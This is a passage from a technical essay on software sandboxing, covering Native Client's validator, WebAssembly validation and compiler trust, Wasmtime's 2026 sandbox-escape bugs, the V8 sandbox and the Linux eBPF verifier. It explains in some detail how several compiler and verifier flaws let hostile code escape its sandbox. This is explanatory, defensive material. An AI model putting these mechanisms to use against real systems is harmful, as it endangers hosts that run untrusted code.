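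Later that year the team was reviewing a replacement validator, which recognises permitted instructions with a generated state machine instead of a hand-written decoder. According to khim in *Move validator_x86_XX.rl out of unreviewed*, its core files came to about 1,000 lines. The contest bugs also prompted Morrisett and colleagues to write a smaller validator, RockSalt, and prove most of it correct. In August 2015 Google's developers were still changing the 64-bit validator, this time to forbid or rewrite certain memory instructions that an attacker might use to flip bits in checked code.

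### The second sandbox

Yee and colleagues planned to back up the validator and the segments, which they called the inner sandbox, with an outer sandbox around the whole process. The outer sandbox uses the operating system's own controls to limit what the process can ask for, without examining the module's code. A module that escapes the inner sandbox therefore still can't open the user's files, for example. The 2009 paper describes the outer sandbox as already developed, but in July of that year Google still listed it among the measures it was implementing. By 2012, according to Rohlf, Native Client ran inside the same sandbox that Chrome used for web pages.

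Native Client's history of bugs justifies this second layer. Between December 2008 and 2012, researchers and Google's own staff found at least six ways for a module to take control of its process: the call through memory, the two-byte jumps, the direction flag, the reused code memory, the bsf and bsr instructions, and the Windows exception. Four of these came from mistakes in the validator's code or in its designers' understanding of the processor, even though the original validator was tiny, well tested and came with a proof. With an outer sandbox, an attacker who found one of these bugs would have needed another to reach the rest of the computer.

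The inner sandbox also protected the outer one. Rohlf explains that attackers often escape a process sandbox through bugs in the operating system's kernel. A Native Client module couldn't call the kernel directly, so an attacker first had to break the inner sandbox or find a flaw in the services that Native Client offered.

Those services turned out to be the easier target. In 2011 Rohlf spent three weeks reviewing the code that passes modules' requests to the browser, and found ten vulnerabilities. At Google's Pwnium hacking competition in 2012, a contestant known as PinkyPie escaped Chrome's sandbox with a chain of bugs. In one step, a Native Client module sent malformed data to the browser's graphics process. It did so through an interface that Native Client provided, so the attack did not depend on a mistake in the validator.

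## What does WebAssembly check, and why must its compiler still be trusted?

In 2017 Google announced that Chrome would move from Native Client to WebAssembly, which engineers from Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple had designed together. A WebAssembly module is bytecode for a virtual machine, whereas a Native Client module was machine code for one kind of processor. A compiler on the host translates the bytecode into machine code for the host's processor. Validating bytecode is much easier than validating machine code, as Native Client had to, but the validator doesn't check the machine code the compiler produces, so the compiler must be trusted too.

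### Checking a function by hand

The imaginary machine keeps its working values on a stack. Each instruction takes its inputs from the top of the stack and puts any result back there. Every value has a type, such as i32 (a 32-bit whole number) or f64 (a 64-bit number with a fractional part), and a function declares the types of its parameters and results. The validator can therefore work out the types on the stack at any point without needing the values.

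The developers of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine for JavaScript and WebAssembly, use a function much like this one as an example in SpiderMonkey's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025). It stores its parameter at address 16 of the module's memory:

```
(func (param i32)
  i32.const 16
  local.get 0
  i32.store)
```

The validator starts with an empty stack and goes through the instructions in order:

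| Instruction | Takes from the stack | Puts on the stack | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| i32.const 16 | nothing | the number 16, an i32 | i32 |
| local.get 0 | nothing | the parameter, an i32 | i32, i32 |
| i32.store | a value and an address, both i32 | nothing | empty |

The function declares no result and the stack ends up empty, so the validator accepts it. Without the first instruction, the stack would hold only one of the two values the store needs, and the validator would reject the function. It would also reject the function if the parameter were an f64. The validator rejects some harmless functions too, such as one that leaves an extra number on the stack, but this hardly matters in practice because compilers can easily avoid producing such code.

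The check does not depend on the address 16. The example module has 65,536 bytes of memory, but the function would also pass if it stored to address 4,000,000,000.

### Jumps without addresses

WebAssembly code consists of nested blocks, and a branch can only refer to a block that encloses it, using 0 for the innermost, 1 for the next one out, and so on. A branch to an ordinary block goes to its end, and a branch to a loop goes back to its start. A program cannot express a jump into the middle of an instruction, so WebAssembly needs nothing like Native Client's bundles.

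Each block also declares which types it takes from the stack and which it leaves there. When the validator reaches a branch, it compares the current stack with the types declared for the branch's destination. Every iteration of a loop starts with the same types, so the validator can check the code in one pass, without following branches or repeating loops.

A direct call also identifies its function by number, and the validator confirms that the function exists and that the values on the stack match its parameter types. For an indirect call, the program computes a position in a table of functions as it runs, so the validator can't know which function will be called. The compiler has to insert code to check that the position is inside the table and that the function there has the expected type.

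### What type soundness guarantees

In *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (2017), Haas, Rossberg and colleagues wrote these rules in mathematical notation and stated what follows from them. A function in a validated module can only finish with results of the declared types, run forever, or trap, meaning it stops with a controlled error, for instance after dividing by zero.

This property is called type soundness, and its proof has two parts. The first shows that running one instruction from a well-typed state leaves the machine in another well-typed state. The second shows that in any well-typed state, the program has finished, has trapped, or has a next step defined by the rules. Conrad Watt's *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (2018) describes his complete proof, written for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. His work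 exposed several problems in the official specification, which was then revised.

The theorem gives the host strong protection but protects the module itself less. A module can read and write only its linear memory and its own variables, and it can call outside code only through functions the host has given it. Return addresses are outside linear memory, so a module can't overwrite them. But a C program with a buffer overflow can still corrupt its own data when compiled to WebAssembly.

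However, the theorem is about the imaginary machine, where an address beyond the end of memory causes a trap by definition. On a real processor, the host has to cause that trap.

### Keeping addresses in range

The obvious method is to compare each address with the size of the memory. In the machine code that SpiderMonkey's developers show, four instructions come before the load. They fetch the memory's current size, compare the address with it, jump to the load if the address is smaller, and otherwise trap. The check slows every access, makes the program larger and uses some of the processor's branch-prediction capacity.

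The masking that Wahbe and colleagues used in 1993 would add less overhead, but it lets a program continue after an out-of-bounds access, whereas WebAssembly requires a trap.

On 64-bit processors, engines can usually avoid the comparison by using guard regions. An ordinary WebAssembly address is a 32-bit number, or index, and each load or store can add a constant offset, also of 32 bits. The largest address a program can form is therefore:

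(2^32 − 1) + (2^32 − 1) = 2^33 − 2

Every access starts less than 8 GB (2^33 bytes) from the beginning of the memory. The engine reserves that whole range of addresses for the module but makes only the part the module owns accessible. If the module owns 64 KB, an access to any address from 65,536 upwards hits a page the operating system has marked as forbidden. The hardware then stops the program and the engine reports a trap, so the compiler adds no comparison to check the address.

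According to *fast webassembly memory* (2023), the engines in Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use this method. Firefox reserves only 4 GB for the index and about 32 MB for offsets, and uses explicit comparisons for larger offsets, which are rare.

Reserving addresses takes up almost no physical memory, but the number of addresses is limited. Most 64-bit machines use only 48 bits of an address, enough for at most 2^48 / 2^33 = 32,768 reservations of 8 GB. A browser is unlikely to reach this limit, but a server with many thousands of customers' modules in one process might.

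The method doesn't work for 64-bit memories, which Firefox and Chrome began to support in early 2025. An index can be as large as 2^64 − 1, and no host can reserve that many addresses. The engine must go back to comparing each index with the memory's size, and SpiderMonkey's developers report that this makes programs run 10% to more than 100% slower. They recommend 64-bit memories only for programs that need more than 4 GB.

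### A compiler after the check

Native Client's validator checked the compiler's output, the bytes that the processor would run. WebAssembly's validator checks the bytecode before a compiler translates it into machine code, which no later program checks.

The compiler must insert the bounds comparisons or set up the guard regions, emit a table check for every indirect call, send each jump to the intended place, and keep track of which register holds which value. It also optimises the code by merging or removing calculations and tests where it can. A mistake in any of these steps can turn a valid module into machine code that reads the host's memory, without contradicting the type soundness theorem.

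There were good reasons to accept this. One WebAssembly file runs on any processor, and the compiler can use each processor's strengths. Browser makers also already relied on large compilers for JavaScript, so adding WebAssembly didn't require them to trust a new kind of software. But the decision moved most of the risk from the checker to the compiler, and recent events at the Wasmtime project show how large that risk is.

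### Wasmtime in 2026

Wasmtime runs WebAssembly outside browsers, for example on servers that run customers' code. The Bytecode Alliance, a non-profit group, maintains it. Its default compiler is Cranelift, and a newer one, Winch, optimises less.

On 9 April 2026 the Wasmtime project published 12 security advisories, three times as many as in all of 2025. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) explains that the team found 11 of them with large language models in a three-week search. Several AI agents read the code, concentrating on the two compilers and the parts of the runtime where Rust's usual safety checks are off. They then tried to confirm each suspected bug by writing a program to trigger it. A user reported the twelfth bug, which was minor.

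Six of the 11 bugs were in the compilers, four in Winch and two in Cranelift. Three more were in code that passes text between modules. Both bugs that the project rated critical were compiler bugs that let a module escape its sandbox. The agents also found minor bugs in wasmparser, the library that validates modules for Wasmtime, but none had security consequences. This is only weak evidence that the validator is easier to get right than the compiler, because the agents were mainly searching other code.

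One critical bug affected Cranelift on ARM64 processors. A single ARM64 load instruction can shift an index left and add it to a base address. Shifting left by 3 places, for example, multiplies the index by 8 to find an item in a list of eight-byte items. Cranelift tries to use this instruction in place of a separate address calculation. According to GCVE's *GHSA-JHXM-H53P-JM7W* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, Cranelift's test for a suitable shift used the wrong mask, so it sometimes made the replacement even when the instruction would compute a different address. The compiled code then checked the bounds of the correct address but loaded from the wrong one.

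Suppose, for illustration, that the compiler mistakes a shift of 35 places for a shift of 3, and that a hostile module supplies the index 2^29:

| | Calculation | Address, counted from the start of linear memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check | 2^29 × 2^35 = 2^64, which wraps round to 0 in a 64-bit register | 0 |
| Load | 2^29 × 2^3 = 2^32 | 4 GB |

Address 0 is inside the memory, so the check passes, but the load reads data 4 GB further on. By choosing other indices, a module could read and write any part of the host's memory. The researchers who had formally verified Cranelift's translation rules missed this bug because their model was older than the faulty rule.

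However, the bug affected only 64-bit memories, where the engine compares addresses explicitly, and only if the host had turned off Wasmtime's Spectre protections, which are on by default.

The other critical bug was in Winch. An index has 32 bits but sits in a 64-bit register, and Winch relied on the upper half always being zero. OSV's *CVE-2026-34987* (2026) describes a working attack on ARM64 that reached up to 32 KB before the start of linear memory or about 4 GB after it, whatever the size of the guard regions. Variants might have reached any address in the process. Native Client's 64-bit validator had relied on the same assumption about the bsf and bsr instructions, which also let modules escape. Winch isn't the default compiler, so most hosts were safe from this bug as well.

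The remaining compiler bugs were milder. For instance, the second Cranelift bug made some older x86 processors load eight bytes more than necessary. According to OSV's *GHSA-qqfj-4vcm-26hv* (2026), this could crash the host under certain settings.

#### October and December

The search found nothing new after its second week, but on 19 October the project announced two more sandbox escapes in Cranelift. The maintainers rated both 9.9 out of 10 for severity (The Hacker News, *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes*, 2026). Both were present in at least one of the versions released in April to fix the earlier bugs.

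The first flaw affected every kind of processor. While it translates a function, Cranelift numbers each intermediate value and stores that number in a fixed number of bits. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), an entry in a public tracker of security flaws, explains that a function with enough values made the numbers overflow without warning, so Cranelift used the wrong value. An attacker who wrote the function carefully could influence which wrong value it used, and possibly break out of the sandbox. Wasmtime 43 and later versions didn't have the flaw, but version 36, which the project supports for two years, had it until October.

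The second flaw affected every supported version, but only on ARM64. WebAssembly's br_table instruction chooses a branch from a list by number. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026) explains that when the list had more than about 256,000 branches, Cranelift gave a conditional jump the wrong destination, and a module could use it to jump to an arbitrary place in the code. The cause is probably the jump's limited range. A conditional jump on ARM64 can reach about 1 MB ahead, and 256,000 four-byte table entries fill about that much space.

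Another Cranelift flaw became public on 4 December. The distances stored in various jumps could overflow at the extremes of their range. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) rates its severity at 9.8 and lists the fixed versions as 36.0.24, 48.0.11, 50.0.4 and 51.0.1.

All three later flaws seem to involve a number that became too large for the space the compiler had allowed for it. Ordinary programs are rarely large enough to trigger such flaws, and random tests tend to use small functions, so the flaws can go unnoticed for years. But an attacker can generate a function as large as the host will accept.

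As of 26 October, The Hacker News had found no reports of attacks using either of that month's flaws. An attacker needs the host to compile a module the attacker has chosen, so services that run strangers' code are most at risk. Fastly, an edge-computing company, uses Wasmtime to run such code.

A checker like Native Client's, run on Cranelift's output, would probably have stopped most of these escapes. It would have rejected both the ARM64 load and Winch's uncleared registers, because nothing confined the address that the code actually used. The mixed-up values are less certain. If every address is forced into the sandbox just before use, it doesn't matter much if the compiler picks the wrong value, unless that value is one of the host's own pointers.

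### Browser engines

A browser runs WebAssembly and JavaScript in the same engine, and the two share compiler code. SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine, has nine interpreters and compilers, which translate the same program in different ways depending on how often it runs. In *Mohabi*, Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) consider browsers' WebAssembly implementations so buggy that they treat the code as "effectively unsandboxed". The group includes three Mozilla engineers who work on Firefox.

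Chrome's engine, V8, has a similar history. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) reports that every Chrome exploit found in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and that 60% of those bugs were in V8. It gives the example of a loop that goes through an array, converts each element to a number and sometimes writes a new value in its place. Converting an element can run an attacker's function, which can shrink the array to a single element. If the compiler has removed the bounds check on the write because the loop has just read the same position, the write lands outside the array.

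Writing the compiler in a memory-safe language such as Rust wouldn't prevent this, because the faulty access is in the code that the compiler produces, and Rust's rules apply only to the compiler's own code. Wasmtime is written in Rust, and its two compilers still had the flaws described above. Turning off the just-in-time compiler would help only partly. About half of the bugs that attackers had exploited in V8 were in other parts of the engine, and users would lose the speed-up from compilation, which Sharma and colleagues cite as 3.5 to 7 times for SpiderMonkey.

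Google's engineers therefore added a second barrier, the V8 sandbox. They designed it assuming that an attacker can already read and write anything in V8's heap, the memory where it keeps JavaScript objects. The heap sits inside a reserved region of 1 TB. Objects in it contain 40-bit offsets from the start of the region instead of ordinary pointers, which an attacker could change to point anywhere. Since 2^40 bytes is 1 TB, no offset can point outside the region. To refer to anything outside it, an object holds a position in a table of permitted pointers, much as a WebAssembly indirect call does. V8's developers measured a slowdown of about 1% or less.

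An attacker now needs two bugs, one to corrupt the heap and one to get out of the region. The second is often in trusted code that uses a number from the heap without checking it. For example, V8 sets aside a list outside the region for the names of an object's properties, then fills it using a count stored in the object. If an attacker has increased that count, V8 writes past the end of the list. Adding a bounds check fixes this, and V8's developers say nearly all the escapes found by 2024 were about as simple. They hope the sandbox will be easier to defend than V8 itself.

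*Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* (2025) counts the V8 sandbox as a form of SFI. The sandbox confines memory access by restricting the form of addresses, but it has no checker to confirm that the machine code from V8's compilers follows the rules. The stack, which holds return addresses, is also outside the protected region. Sharma and colleagues call the sandbox unsound and say that attackers have often bypassed it and a similar one in Safari. It can still be useful as an extra layer of defense, and Cloudflare's *Safe in the sandbox* describes using it that way on servers where V8 runs customers' programs.

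### Checking the compiler's output

The direct remedy is to run a second checker on the compiler's output. Evan Johnson, David Thien and colleagues built one, VeriWasm, and described it in *Доверяй, но проверяй* ("Trust, but verify", 2021). VeriWasm checked x86-64 machine code from Lucet, a WebAssembly compiler that Fastly had built on Cranelift.

VeriWasm first works out which instructions can follow which. It then uses abstract interpretation to track roughly what each register holds, such as "the start of linear memory" or "a number below 4 GB". A load is safe if its address is the sum of those two, because the guard region covers whatever lies beyond the module's own memory. VeriWasm rejects the load if it can't establish that the number is below 4 GB. Winch later had a bug of this kind, where the number could be too large. VeriWasm applies similar tests to the stack and to indirect calls.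 Johnson and colleagues proved the method sound and reported that it detected bugs without any false rejections, and Fastly put it to use.

Verifying compiled code with a second checker hasn't become standard, probably for several reasons. Native Client's validator could look for a fixed pair of adjacent instructions because its designers made every compiler produce that pair. Cranelift doesn't have to follow a fixed pattern, so it may put a bounds check far from the load it protects, or merge two checks into one, and a second checker has to work out why the result is safe. This makes the checker larger and dependent on how one compiler generates code, so an improvement to the compiler can make the checker wrongly reject customers' working programs. VeriWasm was written for Lucet, which nobody maintained after Fastly replaced it with Wasmtime. A browser also has to compile code while the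 user waits, so any extra analysis delays the page.

After April, the Bytecode Alliance planned more searches with language models, more random testing on ARM64, and proofs of Cranelift's translation rules that run again whenever someone changes the rules. Its plans didn't include a checker for the finished machine code.

Sharma and colleagues went further with Mohabi, a Firefox prototype that puts all of SpiderMonkey inside an SFI sandbox, including the machine code it generates while a web page is open. SpiderMonkey's compilers all emit machine code through one shared component, so the group could add the masking there. A validator then examines every memory page of executable code in the sandbox, so the compilers don't have to be trusted, as in Native Client. The validator caught missing masks in unusual cases that Sharma and colleagues say they would otherwise have overlooked. The sandbox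 confines only writes, since Firefox already keeps different sites in separate processes. It adds about 24% to the running time of two standard browser benchmarks.

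## How does the Linux eBPF verifier decide that a program is safe?

eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel, at points called hooks where the kernel stops to run them. Edge (2023), in *BPF and security*, reports a talk on their uses by Alexei Starovoitov, who created eBPF. Networking programs read incoming packets and can change or drop them. Facebook once fended off an attack of 500 gigabits per second with a program that ran in the network driver. Tracing programs observe what the system is doing, and Android uses them to count how much data a phone exchanges with each site. Security programs run when the kernel is about to allow an operation, such as mounting a disk, and can refuse it.

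If a Native Client module escaped its inner sandbox, the operating system still restricted its process. The kernel has no outer sandbox because it controls all of the machine's memory and devices, so a hostile eBPF program that gets past the verifier may be able to take over the machine.

Starovoitov says that eBPF has "practically no run-time checks", so the verifier has to establish before a program runs that each memory access will be in bounds. The kernel could instead confine programs by masking every address, as software fault isolation does. Checking bounds in advance is much harder than what Native Client's validator had to do, since the verifier must work out what values the program will compute.

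### From loading to running

Programmers usually write eBPF programs in C, and a compiler turns them into bytecode for an imaginary machine with eleven 64-bit registers, r0 to r10. According to *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026), a system call then passes the bytecode to the kernel, the verifier checks it, a just-in-time compiler translates it into machine code, and the kernel attaches that code to a hook. As with WebAssembly, the just-in-time compiler runs after the check, so it is part of the trusted base.

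The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes two passes. The first checks only the program's structure and rejects programs with unreachable instructions. It originally rejected all loops too, but newer kernels accept loops that the verifier can follow to the end within its limit of one million instructions. The second pass starts at the first instruction and simulates every path the program might take. The verifier doesn't know what data the program will receive, so it uses abstract interpretation and records what each register could hold.

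### Types and ranges

Every register has a type. At the start, r1 points to the context, which is the data the kernel passes to the program, and r10 points to the top of a 512-byte stack. The program can't read any other register before writing to it. If a program adds two pointers, the result is a plain number, which the program can't use as an address.

A program must test some pointers before it can use them. For example, a program can look up an entry in a map, a table that keeps data between runs, but the entry may not exist. The lookup therefore returns a "pointer or null", which the program must compare with null before using. Packets vary in length, so a program that wants to read the first 14 bytes must add 14 to the packet's starting address and compare the result with the packet's end. The verifier then allows the read only on the branch where the 14 bytes fit.

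For a plain number, the verifier tracks the smallest and largest values it could have, and comparisons narrow that range. After a test for "greater than 8", the number is at least 9 on one branch and at most 8 on the other.

The same 64 bits can represent a signed or an unsigned number, and a program may compare them either way. In 2016 the verifier kept only one lower and one upper limit for both. Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, shows a program that exploited this. It takes an unknown number and exits if the number, read as unsigned, is greater than 2^64 − 1. No number is, so the test excludes nothing, but the verifier set the lower limit to 0. The program then exits if the number, read as signed, is greater than 1, and the verifier set the upper limit to 1. The verifier therefore treated the number as 0 or 1 and let the program use it as an offset for a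 write. But −8 also passes both tests, since its bits read as unsigned are 2^64 − 8, and the write then lands eight bytes before the start of the object.

Since 2017 the verifier has tracked signed and unsigned limits separately. In Yu's example the upper unsigned limit stays at 2^64 − 1, so the verifier rejects the program. eBPF can also compare just the lower 32 bits of a register, and the verifier later began tracking signed and unsigned ranges for those bits too, for a total of four ranges.

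### Tristate numbers

A range can't express that a number is even, or that a particular bit is set. The verifier therefore also keeps a tristate number, or tnum, which marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown (x). For example, 01x0 stands for 4 or 6. The kernel stores a tristate number as two 64-bit words, where one marks the unknown bits and the other marks the bits known to be 1.

The Linux kernel documentation gives an example in which a program reads a byte, sets one of its bits and adds 1. With the ranges added, and leaving out the higher bits, which are all known to be 0, the verifier's knowledge changes as follows:

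| Instruction | Tristate number | Unsigned range |
|---|---|---|
| Read a byte | x xxx xxx x | 0 to 255 |
| OR with 64 | x 1xx xxx x | 64 to 255 |
| Add 1 | x xxx xxx xx | 65 to 256 |

The last step loses the known bit because adding 1 can carry all the way up to a ninth bit, as in 255 + 1 = 256. The tristate number alone would allow anything from 0 to 511, but the range is still narrow. Sometimes the tristate number is more precise. If the range is 2 to 6 and the tristate number is 01x0, the verifier can raise the lower limit to 4. This exchange of information is called reduction.

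### Checking a program that reads an array

The following program puts an eight-byte array on the stack and reads one of its bytes at random:

```
1: *(u64 *)(r10 - 8) = 1234
2: call bpf_get_prandom_u32
3: r0 &= 7
4: r1 = r10
5: r1 += -8
6: r1 += r0
7: r0 = *(u8 *)(r1 + 0)
8: exit
```

Line 1 fills the array, line 2 puts a random number in r0, and line 3 keeps only its last three bits. Lines 4 to 6 compute the address of the chosen byte, and line 7 reads it. The verifier tracks the registers like this:

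| After line | r0 | r1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not yet written | pointer to the context |
| 2 | any number, all 64 bits unknown | unreadable, because a call clears r1 to r5 |
| 3 | 0 to 7 in all four ranges; tristate number 0…0xxx | unreadable |
| 4 | 0 to 7 | stack pointer, offset 0 |
| 5 | 0 to 7 | stack pointer, offset −8 |
| 6 | 0 to 7 | stack pointer, offset −8 to −1 |
| 7 | 0 to 255 | stack pointer, offset −8 to −1 |
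| 8 | the program ends | |

At line 7 the verifier has to confirm that the byte is on the stack and that the program has already written to it. The offset is between −8 and −1, and line 1 wrote to all eight of those bytes, so the verifier accepts the program.

Without line 3, r0 could be any 64-bit number when the program adds it to r1. The address could then be anywhere in memory, so the verifier rejects the program. It also rejects the program if the mask is 15 instead of 7, because the offset would be between −8 and 7 and the program could read past the top of the stack.

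The mask resembles the ones that software fault isolation inserts, but the verifier doesn't look for any particular instruction. The programmer could replace line 3 with a comparison that skips to the end if r0 is greater than 7, and the verifier would again find a range of 0 to 7.

### Pruning

Twenty "if" statements in a row can create 2^20 paths, or about a million. To avoid following them all to the end, the verifier saves its state at certain instructions. When another path reaches the same instruction, the verifier compares the new state with the saved ones. If a saved state covers every possibility in the new one, the verifier abandons the path, because it has already checked the rest of the program for all those values. For example, if it has checked the rest with r0 between 0 and 7, it can skip a path where r0 is between 2 and 5, but not one where r0 is between 0 and 9.

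The comparison can ignore any register whose value the rest of the program won't use. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation, two paths meet with r0 equal to 1 on one and 0 on the other. The next instruction overwrites r0, so the verifier follows only one of the paths further.

Pruning is also a risk. If the verifier wrongly decides that a saved state covers a new one, it leaves a path unchecked.

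### States that no number fits

On any path a program can take, a register's real value must fit all of the verifier's descriptions of it. Linux 7.1 used five, the four ranges and the tristate number. But the verifier also follows some paths that no run can take, and there the descriptions may contradict each other, so that no number fits them all. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) traces a long series of kernel bugs to these empty states.

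In one of their examples, a register always holds 15. Its tristate number is 1111, but its range is the looser 0 to 15. The program then branches if the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated the branch as possible and narrowed the range there to 0 to 10. The range and the tristate number each looked normal, but no number fitted both. Reduction then raised the range's lower limit to 15, above its upper limit of 10.

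The verifier had no way to represent "no possible value". When it detected a reversed range like this, it logged a warning, reset the register to "any number" and continued. Accepted programs were still safe, because the code on such a path never runs, but the verifier might reject that code because of the register's wider range. This caused a production outage for Cilium, which uses eBPF to connect and protect containers in data centres. After a machine restarted, the kernel rejected Cilium's valid programs, and a whole cluster lost its network connections.

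Kernel developers spent more than three years fixing such cases one by one. A general fix is difficult because the values a tristate number allows can have gaps between them. For example, the tristate number x10x allows 4, 5, 12 and 13, so the range 7 to 9 falls entirely in the gap between 5 and 12. Reduction misses this contradiction because it compares the range only with the lowest and highest allowed values, 4 and 13.

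Vishwanathan and colleagues find these gaps with an "abstract step function", which returns the next number after a given one that fits the description. To test the range 7 to 9, the verifier first checks whether 7 fits x10x. It doesn't, so the verifier looks for the next number that does:

1. It copies the bits of 7, which is 0111 in binary, into the unknown positions of x10x. This gives 0101, or 5, which is too small.
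2. The highest bit where 5 and 7 differ is the second from the right, which the tristate number fixes at 0. Nothing further right can make up for that, so the verifier must turn an unknown bit further left from 0 to 1. The only one is the leftmost.
3. It sets that bit and clears the unknown bits to its right, which gives 1100, or 12.

Since 12 is greater than 9, no number fits both. The kernel does this in a few operations, without trying each number in turn. It sets the fixed bits to 1 so that a single addition carries across them to the next unknown bit, then restores them.

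The 32-bit ranges are harder to handle because they don't constrain the upper half of a register. The numbers that fit them repeat 2^32 times across the 64-bit range, so searching through the repeats could take billions of steps. Vishwanathan and colleagues instead split the 64-bit ranges into pieces according to their lower halves. This leaves at most 12 combinations of ranges to compare with the tristate number, and each takes at most two steps.

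Narrowing never discards a value that could occur after a branch, so if it leaves no possible value, no run can take that branch. The verifier can then skip the branch before any contradiction spreads. In tests, this method handled five past kernel bugs that developers had fixed separately. It also accepted five small, safe programs that the ordinary verifier rejected because of code on impossible paths.

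On 5,563 program configurations from Cilium and the kernel's own tests, the two verifiers always gave the same result, and the new one took 1.48% longer on average. The benefit for ordinary programs is therefore small, but an outage like Cilium's is serious enough to justify the extra time. Linux developers have adopted the step function and use it to tighten ranges.

#### Fewer descriptions

Another way to reduce contradictions is to keep fewer descriptions. In April 2026 Eduard Zingerman, one of eBPF's maintainers, replaced each pair of signed and unsigned ranges with a single "circular" range, which treats numbers as points on a clock face where the largest unsigned number comes just before 0. Koike (2026), in *[PATCH 1/2] bpf*, gives the example of −1 to 3. An unsigned range would have to run from 0 to 2^32 − 1 to include all these values, and so would exclude nothing, but a circular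 range can start at 2^32 − 1 and continue for four more places. A circular range can still fall in a gap in a tristate number, so the step function remains useful.

The change also broke pruning, because the code that compares saved states still used the old minimum and maximum values (Zingerman, 2026, *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/cnum_defs.h*). A circular range that crosses both the signed and the unsigned boundary can have a minimum and maximum that span every number, even though the range has a large gap. Pruning could therefore treat a saved state as covering values in that gap, which the verifier had never checked. Zingerman fixed the bug within days.

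### How the verifier grew

The first version of the verifier, in 2014, tracked only constants. As Yu explains, a program could have the kernel copy exactly 8 bytes into a buffer, but it couldn't use a length read from memory, even after checking that the length was between 1 and 8. Developers added pruning three days after the verifier's core code, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025), and were still reworking it in 2025.

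By April 2026 most of the verifier was in one file. Starovoitov (2026), in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/check_btf.c*, reports moving about 8,000 lines into separate files, which left 20,000 in the original. The new file for comparing saved states alone had 1,552 lines. Native Client's original validator had fewer than 600 C statements. The verifier is probably more than ten times as large, even though a statement can take up several lines and some of the moved code modifies programs after the check.

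Much of this difference arises because compilers for Native Client had to produce the patterns its validator accepted, whereas the eBPF verifier has to analyze whatever tests the programmer wrote, in whatever form the compiler left them. Each new kind of pointer or kernel function also needs its own rules. The verifier is still changing. *Linux 7.4-rc2* (Torvalds, 2026) lists 40 eBPF changes by Starovoitov in a single test release that November. One of them concerns scalar evolution, a way of describing how a value changes each time a loop repeats.

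## Which bugs were found in eBPF, and why did Linux close it to ordinary users?

Linux 4.4, released in January 2016, let ordinary users load eBPF programs into the kernel. Edge reports that only two of the 32 program types ever became available to them, and both could only read and drop network packets. But researchers showed several times that a program loaded by an ordinary user could get past the verifier and take over the machine. Since early 2022, new kernels have by default refused eBPF programs from ordinary users.

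### Five flaws in the verifier

The following flaws all made the verifier accept programs that could read or write outside their own memory. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of security flaws.

Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reported CVE-2017-16995 in December 2017. eBPF has two instructions that put a constant into a register. The 64-bit version copies the constant's sign into the upper half of the register, so −1 becomes 64 ones. The 32-bit version fills the upper half with zeros, so −1 becomes 2^32 − 1. The verifier applied the 64-bit rule to both. It could therefore get the result of a comparison wrong and fail to check the branch that would actually run.

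CVE-2020-8835 came from a change meant to make the verifier more precise about 32-bit comparisons. The verifier took a register's smallest and largest possible 64-bit values, cut each down to its lower 32 bits, and used the results as limits for the lower half. These limits could be wrong if the range extended past 2^32. For example, 1 and 2^32 + 1 both became 1, so the verifier recorded that the lower half was exactly 1, although the register could hold 5 or 500. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in March 2020, Manfred Paul used this flaw to take over an Ubuntu machine from an ordinary account.

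Kernel developers removed the calculation and soon added the separate 32-bit ranges. Paul found a flaw in those too, CVE-2021-3490. For bitwise operations such as AND, one function updated the 32-bit ranges and another updated the 64-bit ranges. If the lower halves of the program's values were known, the 32-bit function did nothing, because the 64-bit function was supposed to record the exact result. But the 64-bit function did so only when all 64 bits were known, so if the upper half was unknown, the old limits for the lower half stayed in place.

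*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) explains CVE-2022-23222. The verifier must forbid arithmetic on a pointer that may be null until the program has tested it, and it used a list of such pointer types to do this. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type of pointer that may be null, but nobody added it to the list, so the verifier allowed arithmetic on it. If a program changed a copy of the pointer and then found that the original was null, the verifier wrongly recorded the copy as zero too. Native Client's 64-bit validator had avoided this danger by listing the instructions it permitted, so it rejected any that were left off the list. The eBPF verifier now marks every pointer that may be null with the same flag, so a single test covers them all.

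NVD's *CVE-2026-31413 Detail* describes the most recent of the five bugs, which became public in April 2026. When a register holds either 0 or −1 and the program combines it with a constant by AND or OR, the verifier follows the two possibilities separately. For 0, it recorded the result as 0 without calculating it. That is right for AND, but 0 OR 8 is 8, so the verifier would use 0 in its later bounds checks while the register held 8. After the fix, the verifier evaluates the instruction again for each possibility, which gives the right result for both operations.

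Apart from CVE-2020-8835, a plain mistake in arithmetic, these flaws have much the same cause. Part of the verifier handled one case by a rule that was right only for a similar one. Many parts of the verifier handle the same value, including those for arithmetic, comparisons, memory accesses and pruning, and a developer who adds a feature has to find and update all of them. The circular ranges of April 2026 broke pruning in this way. In another example, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45903*, several kernel functions lacked a flag to show how they used a buffer, so the verifier could treat the buffer's contents as unchanged after a call that might have changed them.

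Writing a new verifier doesn't rule out such bugs. PREVAIL, which Microsoft uses in eBPF for Windows, was written separately from the Linux verifier. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53670* (2026), PREVAIL did not update a pointer's offset after an addition if the register could hold more than one type of pointer, so it checked the old address instead of the new one.

### Where the defects were

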